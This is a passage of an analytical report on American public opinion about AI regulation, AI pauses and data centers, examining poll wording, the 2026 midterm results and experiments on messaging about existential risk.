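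Two weeks before the sponsors unveiled the bill, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress released a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters on the proposal. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports that 68% supported it, including 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and 63% of Republicans, while 25% of all respondents opposed it. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, doesn't say who paid for the poll and paraphrases the question instead of quoting it. As paraphrased, the question described a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. The paraphrase doesn't mention prison terms, a new department or any argument against the bill, any of which might have lowered support.

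A year earlier, another pollster got almost the same result when it asked about a pause alone. For *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), Verasight told 1,509 adults that some experts had proposed a pause on AI that could outperform humans at most tasks, to last until stronger regulations were in place. It gave no opposing argument, and 67% were in favour.

| Policy | Alternative offered | For | Against | Pollster |
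|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% | AI Policy Institute |
| Mandatory standards | Pause on stronger systems | 66% | 21% | AI Policy Institute |
| Pause on stronger systems | No regulation | 63% | 17% | AI Policy Institute |
| Ban on further research | Regulation | 18% | 62% | Searchlight Institute |
| Ban on further research | Unregulated development | 30% | 34% | Searchlight Institute |
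| Pause on AI that outperforms humans | None | 67% | 16% | Verasight |
| Pause and ban on superintelligence | None reported | 68% | 25% | Data for Progress |

The 21% and 68% figures can both be right if many voters like a pause but prefer standards. An invented group of 100 voters, who each rank standards, a pause and no rules, shows how.

| Ranking, from best to worst | Voters |
|---|---|
| Standards, pause, no rules | 55 |
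| Pause, standards, no rules | 24 |
| Standards, no rules, pause | 12 |
| No rules, standards, pause | 9 |

In this group, standards beat a pause by 76 to 24, a pause beats no rules by 79 to 21, and standards beat no rules by 91 to 9, matching the AI Policy Institute's three results with the undecided excluded. The institute didn't ask for full rankings, so other combinations are possible. The 55 voters in the top row prefer standards to a pause, but would choose a pause over no rules. With no federal limits in force, a voter asked only whether to support a pause bill would probably compare it with no rules. Data for Progress's result, also excluding the undecided, is 73 to 27, fairly close to the 79 to 21 for a pause over no rules.

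The two questions also covered different systems. The AI Policy Institute's pause would stop every system stronger than the current ones, while the permanent part of the Sanders/Casar bill applies only to superintelligence. Among the institute's respondents, 82% agreed that companies should not build systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. The bill's pause ends when a regulator has written safety rules, so people who mainly want such rules could support the pause as a way to get them.

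If the rankings look anything like this, support for a pause depends on which alternatives people are offered. Opponents of the Sanders/Casar bill could draw away much of its support by proposing mandatory testing without a pause. If they proposed nothing, people who would have accepted a weaker measure would have only the pause to support.

### When the price is falling behind China

American opponents of strict rules for AI often argue that China would take the lead. In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach to developing AI, to manage potential risks, and rapid advancement, to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that about eight in ten chose the careful approach. The headline goes further than the question, since a voter can want care without accepting a slower pace. The question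 also didn't present losing to China as a result of being careful.

Change Research, a polling company, named a possible drawback of stricter AI rules in its questions. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if the United States might cede its lead to China. Swartz gives no percentage. In March 2025, the company had found that majorities in both parties preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive. For 2026, Swartz reports only that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. Republican support may have slipped, or naming China may have made the choice harder for them.

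Most respondents in the 2025 survey also supported keeping the American lead and slowing China's progress. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 71% said keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage mattered more than giving developers freedom to innovate, while 17% favored the freedom to innovate. Supporters of safety rules and supporters of a race with China can both claim these voters' support until a policy forces voters to choose between the two.

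Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) measures how much people value U.S. leadership in AI, but not what they would give up for it. Of 3,488 adults surveyed in June, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too or not at all important. The share who said extremely or very important was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats, so the China argument probably reduces support for a slowdown more among Republicans than among Democrats.

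Many Americans don't believe the United States leads in AI. Pew found that 36% thought China was more advanced and only 12% thought the United States was, while a third weren't sure. Asking such people whether they would risk America's lead is a weak test, because they may think it is already gone. Those who believe China is ahead might even see a slowdown as more dangerous, though no pollster here separated the two reactions.

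Pew's results may also help explain why polls disagree about age. In the Fox News poll, voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to choose the careful approach, yet other surveys had found older people more worried about the pace of AI. In Pew's survey, 56% of people aged 65 and over thought American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. Older people may dislike the speed of AI but still want their country to be first, so mentioning China would affect their answers more.

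International agreement got less support than any other proposal on which the AI Policy Institute asked for a yes or no, even though it might seem to avoid the trade-off, since a joint slowdown need not hand China the lead. The institute's question on shared safety standards included the objection that China might continue without restrictions. Overall, 55% supported the standards and 26% opposed them, while Republicans supported them by 49% to 33%. In a Fox News (2026) survey in May, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries on AI, and six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently.

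None of these questions included a personal downside to slowing AI. A question that set a slowdown against a delayed cancer treatment might well produce a smaller majority than one about falling behind China. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop AI that works as well as human experts, a larger share than for any other benefit.

### Ways a poll can inflate agreement

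Some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement, a tendency survey researchers call agreement bias. It matters most when a question asks only whether respondents agree with a statement. The AI Policy Institute's three questions of this kind produced its highest figures, between 82% and 86%. One combined the claim that there was a serious risk of losing control of AI with the proposal that Congress address it, so respondents could not support the proposal without seeming to accept the claim. The 86% who wanted a guaranteed off switch didn't have to consider what it might cost or whether anyone could build one.

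Agreement bias can't explain everything, because voters don't simply say yes to every statement about AI in a poll. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, asked voters about well-known statements on AI. Only 38% agreed with the most popular favourable statement, which was about the gains from faster scientific progress.

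Many people also form their opinion during the interview. Few have had to choose between a pause and a licensing scheme, so they answer from whatever the question has just brought to mind. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) found more sceptical answers about AI in war when it asked in general terms than when it described the US military using AI to identify over 2,000 targets in Iran. The second question also mentioned that this pace would have been impossible without AI, which sounds somewhat promotional. The Future of Life Institute's respondents read descriptions of advanced AI and rated lists of its benefits and risks before giving their views on how to govern it. The material covered both sides, but respondents had just spent several minutes thinking about extinction, mass unemployment and cures for disease when they answered.

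Some people in that survey seem to hold these views loosely. Among the respondents who knew least about what AI can do, 39% supported unrestricted development, but the group's two most popular options were heavy regulation and an immediate pause. Some of them probably supported opposite policies within a few minutes.

Organisations that pay for polls choose the questions and decide which answers to publicise. Advocates for AI rules commissioned many of the surveys on pauses and standards, and they can make the results look stronger without falsifying anything. According to one chart in the AI Policy Institute's report, every oversight measure tested gets at least 65% support among Republicans, but elsewhere the report gives 61% of Republicans for government-led standards and 49% for coordinating with allies. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, a release about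 competitive Senate and House races, again leads with the lopsided comparison with no regulation, this time 81% to 6%. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, listed the Fox News result under the claim that 80% of voters say to go slow, repeating the headline's substitution of "slow" for "careful".

A poll is more persuasive when the result is awkward for its sponsor. The AI industry had opposed Alex Bores in his failed run for Congress. In September 2026 he launched an organisation that commissioned a survey of 1,502 registered voters. Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development* that half said AI was moving too fast, but AI came last among 13 issues they cared about.

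The AI Policy Institute, like many such sponsors, used an online opt-in panel, whose members sign themselves up. It weighted the answers to match the population on gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. Weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences between the panel and the public, such as time spent online. The institute's 4.2-point margin of error covers chance variation, assuming the panel otherwise resembles the public. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), another web-panel poll, reports a margin of 4.7 points for a sample of almost the same size. A simple random sample that large would have a margin of about 3.1 points, and heavier weighting widens the margin.

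The AI Policy Institute cites a 2023 check in which YouGov repeated some of the institute's questions and got similar results. This shows that the institute's panel was no less representative than YouGov's, which is also opt-in. A better check comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which recruits its panel at random. In June and July 2026, 68% of its respondents said the government had done too little about AI, and 8% said it had done too much. The demand for regulation is therefore not a product of opt-in panels. The evidence of public support for a pause is weaker, because it comes mostly from online panels and from questions that advocates paid for.

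### An experiment with randomly assembled rules

Academic researchers also study what people value through conjoint experiments, in which respondents compare two proposals that differ in several features at once. A computer picks the features at random, so researchers can work out how much each one changes the chance that people choose a proposal. Respondents don't have to say outright that safety matters more than innovation, which makes it harder for them to give the answer that merely sounds best.

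Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran such an experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each of the eight possible proposals aimed at either people's safety or technological innovation, came from either governments or technology companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. Respondents read a balanced account of the benefits and risks of AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, then chose one proposal from each pair and rated both.

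Giving a proposal a safety aim instead of an innovation aim raised the chance that people chose it by 12 percentage points, from about 44% to about 56%. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. The 12-point figure is an average that includes pairs in which both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. If the computer set each feature independently, about half of all pairs were like this, and in the rest people chose safety by roughly 62% to 38%. This is a clear majority, but far smaller than the eight in ten who chose care over speed when Fox News asked directly.

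The preference for safety was among the strongest in the United States and weakest in India and China. In China it was small enough to be due to chance. Americans also preferred rules from governments to rules from companies, and had no clear preference between national and international rules. Left-right ideology made no difference to any of these choices. Respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than others, and officials spend much of their time with such people.

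Respondents in the experiment couldn't choose a slowdown, pause or ban, and they weren't told how much a safety rule would reduce innovation. They came from a commercial online panel. The experiment does show that people still lean towards safety when they have to weigh it alongside other features of a rule, and when the researchers have no campaign to promote.

### How much of the majority is firm?

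There is a good case that the majority's concern is shallow. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 57% of 6,594 people thought AI was advancing too fast, but that 44% were optimistic about its future development and 41% pessimistic. Many people who say "too fast" seem to be making a mild complaint about something they expect to turn out well. In *Proceed with Caution*, Whittaker (2026) reports that the 1,000 registered voters in a July survey worried most about immediate risks to themselves and their families. Officials could address many of those risks without slowing AI development.

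Different wordings change the size of the majority much more often than they reverse it. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways. Support ranged from 59% to 78%, and opposition never rose above 24%. Majorities for caution also appear in the Fox News poll, which drew its sample from voter records, and in surveys by groups as politically different as Data for Progress and the Institute for Family Studies. Demand Progress' *Instead of Listening to Americans* (2025) cites a Gallup result that 80% of Americans want the government to put AI safety first even if that slows development. If people were making up their opinions entirely on the spot, the results would be unlikely to agree this well across pollsters, wordings and years.

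The answers depend on the question more for some policies than for others. The preference for compulsory safety rules over voluntary ones or none holds in every comparison, though by a smaller margin when the question says that rules may slow AI down or help China. Most people reject an end to AI research whenever they can choose regulation instead. Support for a temporary pause depends on the alternative, since people prefer a pause to inaction but prefer standards to a pause. Nobody has shown that a majority would choose a slowdown for its own sake over safety rules that didn't affect the pace of AI, because the forced-choice questions didn't offer those two options together.

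All of these answers also predate any long campaign by a united party against rules for AI. In a November 2025 survey, Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), Democrats and Republicans were 34 points apart on which of two outcomes worried them more when government regulates business in general, but nine points apart on a similar question about AI. Voters have evidently not yet applied their usual party views on regulation to AI. If Republican leaders persuaded their supporters that AI rules were ordinary government interference, much of the Republican support for those rules could disappear without any change in the technology.

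## Did concern about AI change votes in the 2026 US elections?

Polls of people who voted in the US congressional elections on 3 November 2026 seem to conflict on how much AI mattered to their vote. In exit polls, over half of voters called AI data centers a major factor, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). A week later, Brent Buchanan, the founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said in a webinar on the elections that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote," according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

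Both results can be right, because the pollsters asked different questions. The exit poll named AI data centers and asked voters how much they had mattered. Reason, a libertarian magazine, describes the majority as those who answered that data centers were either crucial or a major factor. Buchanan gave Cygnal's result without quoting the question, but "bottom option" implies that voters picked from a list. Such a list would have reminded voters that AI was a possible answer, but it would also have made AI compete with other issues, which the exit poll didn't do.

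The two polls also differed in subject. Cygnal's option was AI, while the exit polls asked about AI data centers, which people can oppose without having a view on AI. Some headlines did not distinguish between the two. For example, EPIC's *Tech Insider* (2026), a privacy group's excerpt from a news article, carries the headline claim that 56% of voters cited AI in their vote.

### How 56% and 1% can both be true

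An invented electorate of 1,000 voters shows how the form of the question produces both numbers.

| Voters | Weight they give data centers | Call them a major factor | Put them in their top five | Name them as top issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Most important issue | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 140 | Second to fifth | Yes | Yes | No |
| 410 | Sixth or lower, but still major | Yes | No | No |
| 440 | Minor or none | No | No | No |
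| **Total** | | **56%** | **15%** | **1%** |

These answers are consistent with each other, because a voter can call a dozen issues major but can name only one as the most important. Asking whether an issue was major can therefore make any number of issues look decisive. Voters who had watched months of advertisements about data centers would also find it easy to agree afterward that the subject had mattered to them.

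When polls made people choose among issues, few chose AI, both before and after the election. In the May and June survey that Jain reported, 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. AI came last of 13 issues in the September survey for Alex Bores's organisation. In an October NBC News poll, according to Reason, 3% of voters said AI data centers were the most important issue facing the country.

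| Question | Date in 2026 | Subject | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large a factor in your vote? | Election Day | AI data centers | Over half said crucial or major |
| Your two top issues | May–June | AI | 6% |
| Most important issue facing the country | October | AI data centers | 3% |
| What drove your vote | After the election | AI | 1% |

Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, let 3,000 midterm voters pick their five most important issues. Xu, Tang and Smedley (2026) report in *The Receipts* that 60% chose inflation and the cost of living, 39% jobs and the economy, and 34% healthcare. Social Security and Medicare, corruption, and immigration followed, each chosen by between 30% and 33%. AI is not among the issues that *The Receipts* singles out.

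None of these figures shows how many people voted differently because of AI. The exit poll's majority includes lifelong Democrats who oppose data centers but would have voted Democratic anyway. The single-issue figures leave out people for whom data centers tipped a close decision, and people who blame data centers for their electricity bills but named the cost of living as their top issue. Reason argues that this second group is large, because higher electricity prices are voters' main worry about data centers and the cost of living was the top concern in the same NBC poll. If so, the 3% understates the effect of data centers, though the uncounted part is mostly anger about prices.

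Single-issue voters alone could have decided a close race. If 3% of voters in an otherwise tied district vote solely on data centers, and three-quarters of those voters are opposed, the candidate who opposes data centers wins by 1.5 percentage points, or by three points if all of them are opposed. But the *National Pre-election Study* (2026) found Democrats ahead by nine points among likely voters, 53% to 44%, in the last week of October, so something else must explain most of their lead.

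### Forty-one local votes

In 41 local contests people could vote on data centers directly, and in 40 of them they voted against the industry. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted data center development or expressed opposition to it, and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement for data centers and other developments. (Reason counted two exceptions the day after the election. The later tally by Ballotpedia, an election reference site, has one.)

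The measures varied widely in strength. Some Ohio voters banned data center construction outright, and voters in Maine approved a 180-day moratorium, according to TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Others added zoning restrictions. TPM's examples also include a Kansas measure that prohibits a type of battery storage, not data centers. Most of the contests were in Ohio and Illinois, according to Mansoor's *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* (2026).

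The 40-to-1 result exaggerates how united the country is. Data center questions mostly reach local ballots where a data center has been proposed and residents have organised against it, so the 41 places are not a representative sample of American towns. Places that welcomed a data center for its tax revenue had little reason to hold a vote. Still, opponents won nearly every vote, including on proposals meant to help construction, so the opposition is unlikely to have come from only a few vocal residents.

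The votes also crossed party lines. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke at the same webinar as Buchanan, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the areas that passed restrictions. A ballot measure lets a Republican vote against a nearby data center and, on the same ballot, vote for a Republican candidate who supports the industry. In CBS News exit polls, most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

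### Bills, water, noise and AI

Opposition to data centers rose from 49% early in 2026 to 61% in the summer in Annenberg polling, according to PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. Other polls that year found large majorities against having a data center nearby.

| Pollster | Date in 2026 | What respondents judged | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | May | An AI data center in their own community | About 70% |
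| University of Massachusetts | August | Data centers in their own community | 65% |
| *National Pre-election Study* | 27–30 October | New data centers, for the country | 52% |
| NBC News | 3 November | Data centers in their own community | About 75% |

The University of Massachusetts (UMass) survey of 1,000 adults is the most useful for understanding why people oppose having an AI data center nearby, because respondents explained their opposition in their own words. The researchers report in TPM that 28% of respondents raised environmental damage, such as the draining of local water reserves. Another 15% raised their quality of life, including one who named "noise issues, energy issues and visual site" as the main concerns. These two groups make up at most 43% of respondents, so others may have had different motives, possibly including dislike of AI itself. But people might raise the same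 two common concerns about a factory or a motorway.

The *National Pre-election Study* shows that data centers can be unpopular without any mention of AI. It described them as "large facilities that house computer servers for storing and transmitting data" and asked 3,915 likely voters whether building new ones was good or bad for the country. Only 26% said good, while 52% said bad, including 32% who chose "very bad". Many respondents surely thought of AI anyway, after a year of news about it. About half of voters in this study thought new data centers were bad for the country, whereas NBC found that about three-quarters opposed one in their own community. The samples and questions differ, so the gap is approximate, but perhaps a fifth of voters object to the location more than to the data center itself.

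Attitudes to AI also appear to matter. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, the share of voters who preferred no data center fell from 57% to 38% when the data center came with AI safety rules and job protections. Neither condition would have reduced its noise or water use, so roughly a fifth of the voters surveyed seem to have opposed the data center because of what AI companies do or what AI might do to jobs. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the survey used an opt-in panel.

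Campaign workers heard both kinds of complaint. In focus groups, Buchanan heard people call data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether they would expand surveillance. When moderators explained that data centers also support satellite navigation and Netflix, some answered that those services already worked well enough. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, thought voters weren't angry about "any one very specific thing happening with AI" but felt that the world was changing faster and slipping out of their control. Younger union members in Michigan told him they feared AI would end the careers they were just starting.

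Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls data centers a convenient proxy for bigger arguments about the wealth of technology billionaires, their closeness to politicians and the low taxes their companies pay. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, stressed in an interview with Mansoor that many Americans now judge data centers from the experience of living near one, and that blocking a building gives them a tangible way to fight companies they can't otherwise influence.

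These accounts are consistent. Voters had visible complaints, such as their electricity bills or nearby data centers, and resentment of AI and its owners made them less willing to tolerate these problems. Their complaints had little to do with how fast AI was improving. The closest evidence of concern about speed is Mamo's remark about a world that was moving too fast, but that is one adviser's impression from several campaigns and could equally describe prices or the war with Iran.

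### A Democratic landslide

Several writers credited data centers with helping Democrats win. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) reports that three days after the election the party had secured 54 seats in the Senate and 259 in the House, its biggest congressional landslide in half a century. Aronoff points to New Jersey's second district, which Democrats unexpectedly won, in a state with loud protests against data centers.

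A landslide makes it very difficult to isolate the effect of any one issue. Garofalo (2026), who thinks data centers mattered, begins *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* by listing other things that predicted a Democratic victory. Groceries, housing and healthcare were expensive, the war in Iran had affected petrol prices, and the party out of power usually gains in midterm elections. President Trump was also unpopular. When Xu and colleagues surveyed voters about the message they wanted to send with their vote, 27% called for change and 24% gave an answer against Trump. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) describes a winning coalition united against Trump but divided over which issues mattered most.

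Polls that show a Democratic advantage on AI mostly reflect this general advantage. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that a survey by Hart Research for Climate Power, a climate advocacy group, gave Democrats a 21-point lead on AI data centers among battleground voters. Xu and colleagues found similar leads for Democrats as the party more focused on the cost of living (20 points) and healthcare (21 points). Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026) found that voters sided with the progressive position by double digits on AI, but also on costs, corruption, the Iran war and even immigration. Knox's *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all* (2026) reports that NBC's exit polls also found voters preferring Democrats on almost every issue, with the economy as their top concern.

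The exit polls' most quoted finding, that most voters who opposed a local data center backed Democrats, has a similar weakness. CBS News (2026) concludes that the opposition benefited Democratic candidates, and reports that in Ohio such voters chose Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who won a Senate seat. But opponents would lean Democratic even if nobody had voted on the issue, because more Democrats than Republicans oppose data centers. The UMass survey found opposition among 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans. In an invented electorate of 40 Democrats, 20 independents and 40 Republicans, the election would be a tie if party members all voted for their own side and independents split evenly, whatever their views on data centers. At the survey's rates, 57% of data center opponents in that electorate would vote Democratic, even though the issue changed no votes.

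New Jersey's second district is only one case, picked because its result was surprising. Comparing many places would give better evidence. If data centers won votes for Democrats, the party should have gained more where companies were building them, or where its candidates campaigned on them. *Most battleground House races have data centers on the way* (Allen and Baustin, 2026) reports that more than 200 data centers were under way in dozens of competitive House districts in June, so a researcher could compare many such districts with similar ones that had none.

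The available comparison of campaigns suggests that focusing on data centers didn't help Democrats. Reason reports that Democrats who focused their advertising on data centers tended to do worse than those who didn't. Before the election, campaign workers from both parties had also told the *New York Post* that the message was performing badly. Reason suggests that by November every candidate had turned against data centers, so attacking them no longer set a Democrat apart. Democrats in the hardest districts may also have emphasized the issue because their party's usual messages weren't enough there. Either explanation could be true, but neither is evidence that the advertisements won votes.

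### Which Republicans lost

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) concludes that the lawmakers most in favour of accelerating AI were the most likely to lose. Newsweek had rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster), using votes and public statements. Of the 15 House Republicans whose defeats it had counted by the day after the election, 13 were boosters.

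That conclusion requires knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters, and the article doesn't give that number. If half of all House Republicans were boosters, a random group of 15 would contain 13 or more of them less than 0.5% of the time, so the result would be striking. If four-fifths were boosters, it would happen about 40% of the time. Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on the data center part of the scale, which Newsweek labels "Lean Booster", so a high share of boosters is quite likely. Members in safe seats would also have kept them whatever they thought about AI.

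In Newsweek's ratings, the average Democrat scored 1.97 on data centers, far below the Republican average, but the two parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. Voting Democratic was therefore an easy way to punish supporters of data centers, but voters who wanted AI developed more slowly and carefully could learn little from a candidate's party. Some individual candidates did differ, but the parties offered no clear choice on AI safety, so the national election could hardly measure public pressure over it.

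### The AI industry's money

AI companies and investors tried to influence the elections through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates. The largest effort was Leading the Future, a network backed by Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. It announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in August 2025, and its affiliates supported candidates from both parties, according to Mills. Public First, a rival network led by two former members of Congress, one from each party, supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to the network's advocacy arm.

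Leading the Future's first named target was Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Bores lost the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. His defeat could have had many causes, since the primary was crowded and voters in this strongly Democratic district may have liked several candidates' views on AI. A primary should still be a cleaner test than the general election, because a national swing against Republicans can't decide a contest among Democrats. The result does show that sponsoring an AI safety law was not enough to win, even in a year when most Americans told pollsters they wanted more regulation. Other legislators may also have noticed that writing such a law attracts well-funded opponents, whether or not their spending caused Bores's defeat.

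In the general election, money from the AI industry looked more like a handicap. Darline Graham, South Carolina's Republican senator, received $4.5 million from the industry by Newsweek's count, among the largest totals of the campaign. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" in advertisements and beat her in one of the most surprising results of the night. The advertisements attacked Graham over prices and her loyalty to Trump, presenting her as more interested in promoting the president's data center than in reducing her constituents' living expenses. The donations helped Andrews make both attacks because they seemed to explain Graham's priorities and her loyalty. Democrats also won Senate seats that night in Texas and Iowa, which had also long voted Republican, so Andrews's win was part of a wider swing.

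Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that super PACs supporting AI struggled to turn their spending into victories. Their win rates can mislead in either direction. A committee can improve its record by backing incumbents who are certain to win, so only competitive races provide much evidence. But in a year like 2026, a committee that supported Republicans in competitive races would have lost most of them even if no voter had heard of AI. A fair test would compare those candidates with Republicans in similar districts who had no support from AI super PACs.

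Democratic campaigns and their outside allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centers, more than the amount Leading the Future announced at its launch. Their strategists probably thought the issue mattered to voters, but Reason's finding about the advertisements suggests that some of them were wrong.

### Politicians who moved before the vote

The clearest sign of electoral pressure is a politician who changes position before an election. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of data centers as election day approached. Mamo, who pointed this out, took it as a sign of growing public resistance but acknowledged that he hadn't seen their private polling. Shapiro won. Abbott lost despite the shift, which may have come too late for voters to believe it.

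Jon Husted, the Republican senator whom Brown defeated in Ohio, sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would have stopped households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers require, but the bill failed to pass. Brown ran an advertisement accusing Husted of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires. Both men competed over who would protect Ohioans from the cost of data centers, and neither the bill nor the advertisement addressed how companies would use the computers inside them.

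By late August, opposition to data centers had led Trump to defend the industry instead, according to *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026). He posted that month that communities that refused data centers would end up "backwards and poor". Because Trump is not on the ballot, he can ignore pressure that a governor seeking re-election has to respond to, at least until his party loses.

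Local officials felt the most direct pressure. At a New Jersey meeting broadcast by PBS News, a resident told officials to end a data center project, resign immediately or face legal action. Few members of Congress have heard a similar demand about the pace of AI research.

### Slower AI, or data centers somewhere else?

The Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans all campaigned on hard-line positions on data centers, and many data centers are being built in all three states, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Mansoor adds that all three candidates promised moratoriums on new data centers. A statewide moratorium would hurt an AI company much more than a ban in one township, because it would remove hundreds of possible sites at once. The governors would generally need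 their legislatures to pass one.

If enough states did so, the effect could reach AI development itself. Companies need more computing power to train larger models and run experiments, and a shortage of sites would make that power more expensive and slower to arrive. This is the best argument that the vote could slow AI. It depends on the restrictions lasting and spreading, and the 2026 results give reason to doubt both. The Maine moratorium runs for 180 days. Mamo, though a Democratic adviser, was wary of reading a national mandate into the results, because parts of the country still want the investment. Companies can build there or abroad, and keep using their existing data centers in the meantime. Earlier campaigns against missile bases and reactors had the same problem, because moving a project can satisfy the people who live near it without stopping the program.

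Cygnal's survey suggests there may be wider demand for action against the AI industry. When asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. The UMass researchers argue in TPM that Democrats now have an electoral incentive to put AI regulation on the agenda of the new Congress. They are probably right that few voters would punish a party for trying. But a crackdown could mean higher taxes, electricity charges or rules on layoffs. And since voters gave AI as the reason for 1% of votes, officials have little reason to fear them if the rules turn out weak.

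The elections also could not show how voters respond to visible acceleration, because METR's assessment of Anthropic came out two days after the polls closed. Voters had heard warnings from AI executives, but they mostly saw data centers being built. In 2026 they put real pressure on officials over where companies could build data centers and who would pay for the electricity, but only weak, indirect pressure over how fast AI should improve. A law that made companies pay for their own grid connections, limit their noise and stop drawing on scarce water would address many of the voters' complaints and still let companies train their next models as fast as before.

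## Do warnings of self-improving AI change what the public wants?

A warning that AI has begun to improve itself could change what people believe about the danger, which policies they support, or how important they consider AI compared with their other concerns (its salience). Any of these can change without the others. A voter might decide that AI is more dangerous than she had thought but still prefer the same safety standards. Researchers have mostly measured beliefs about the danger, which a survey can record in a minute. Officials care more about salience, but experiments measure it badly because someone who has just read a page about AI will probably rank it higher than she would a week later.

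### What the experiments tested

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed each participant five real headlines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*. All five were on one theme: existential risk, immediate harms or benefits. In an experiment summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told people that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked which of 18 messages about AI people found most compelling. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard.

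| Study | Date | People | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | February–June 2024 | 10,800 in the US and UK, in three experiments | A group that saw no headlines |
| Menon and Zhang | March 2024 | 2,440 US adults | A group given no date |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 20–21 October 2025 | 1,063 people in the US | The other messages |
| Kestin and Soares | 11 March 2026 | 89 people who answered twice | The same people before the talk |

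None of these studies tested how people respond to being told that AI systems are doing AI research, and no other published experiment appears to have done so. The closest substitutes are the short timelines and the headlines about catastrophe, since a warning about recursive self-improvement usually includes both ideas.

### Effects on belief

In the headline experiments, reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the average rating rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one point. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31, which could be due to chance after correcting for the number of effects tested. Whichever headlines people saw, they thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses,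 than a catastrophe.

The Harvard talk seems to have changed people's views too. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the physicist Greg Kestin gave counterarguments. The event lasted about an hour. Beforehand, the 89 people put the chance that AI would kill or permanently disempower humanity at 50.5% on average, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Afterwards they put it at 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it.

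This is weak evidence about the general public. People who attend a talk with that title are already interested in the danger, and only about half of the roughly 180 attendees completed both surveys. There was no control group, such as the audience of a different lecture answering the same questions twice. Some people may have raised their estimates because they felt the speaker and the rest of the audience expected it, a possibility Kestin and Soares acknowledge. Soares was also reporting on the effect of his own talk.

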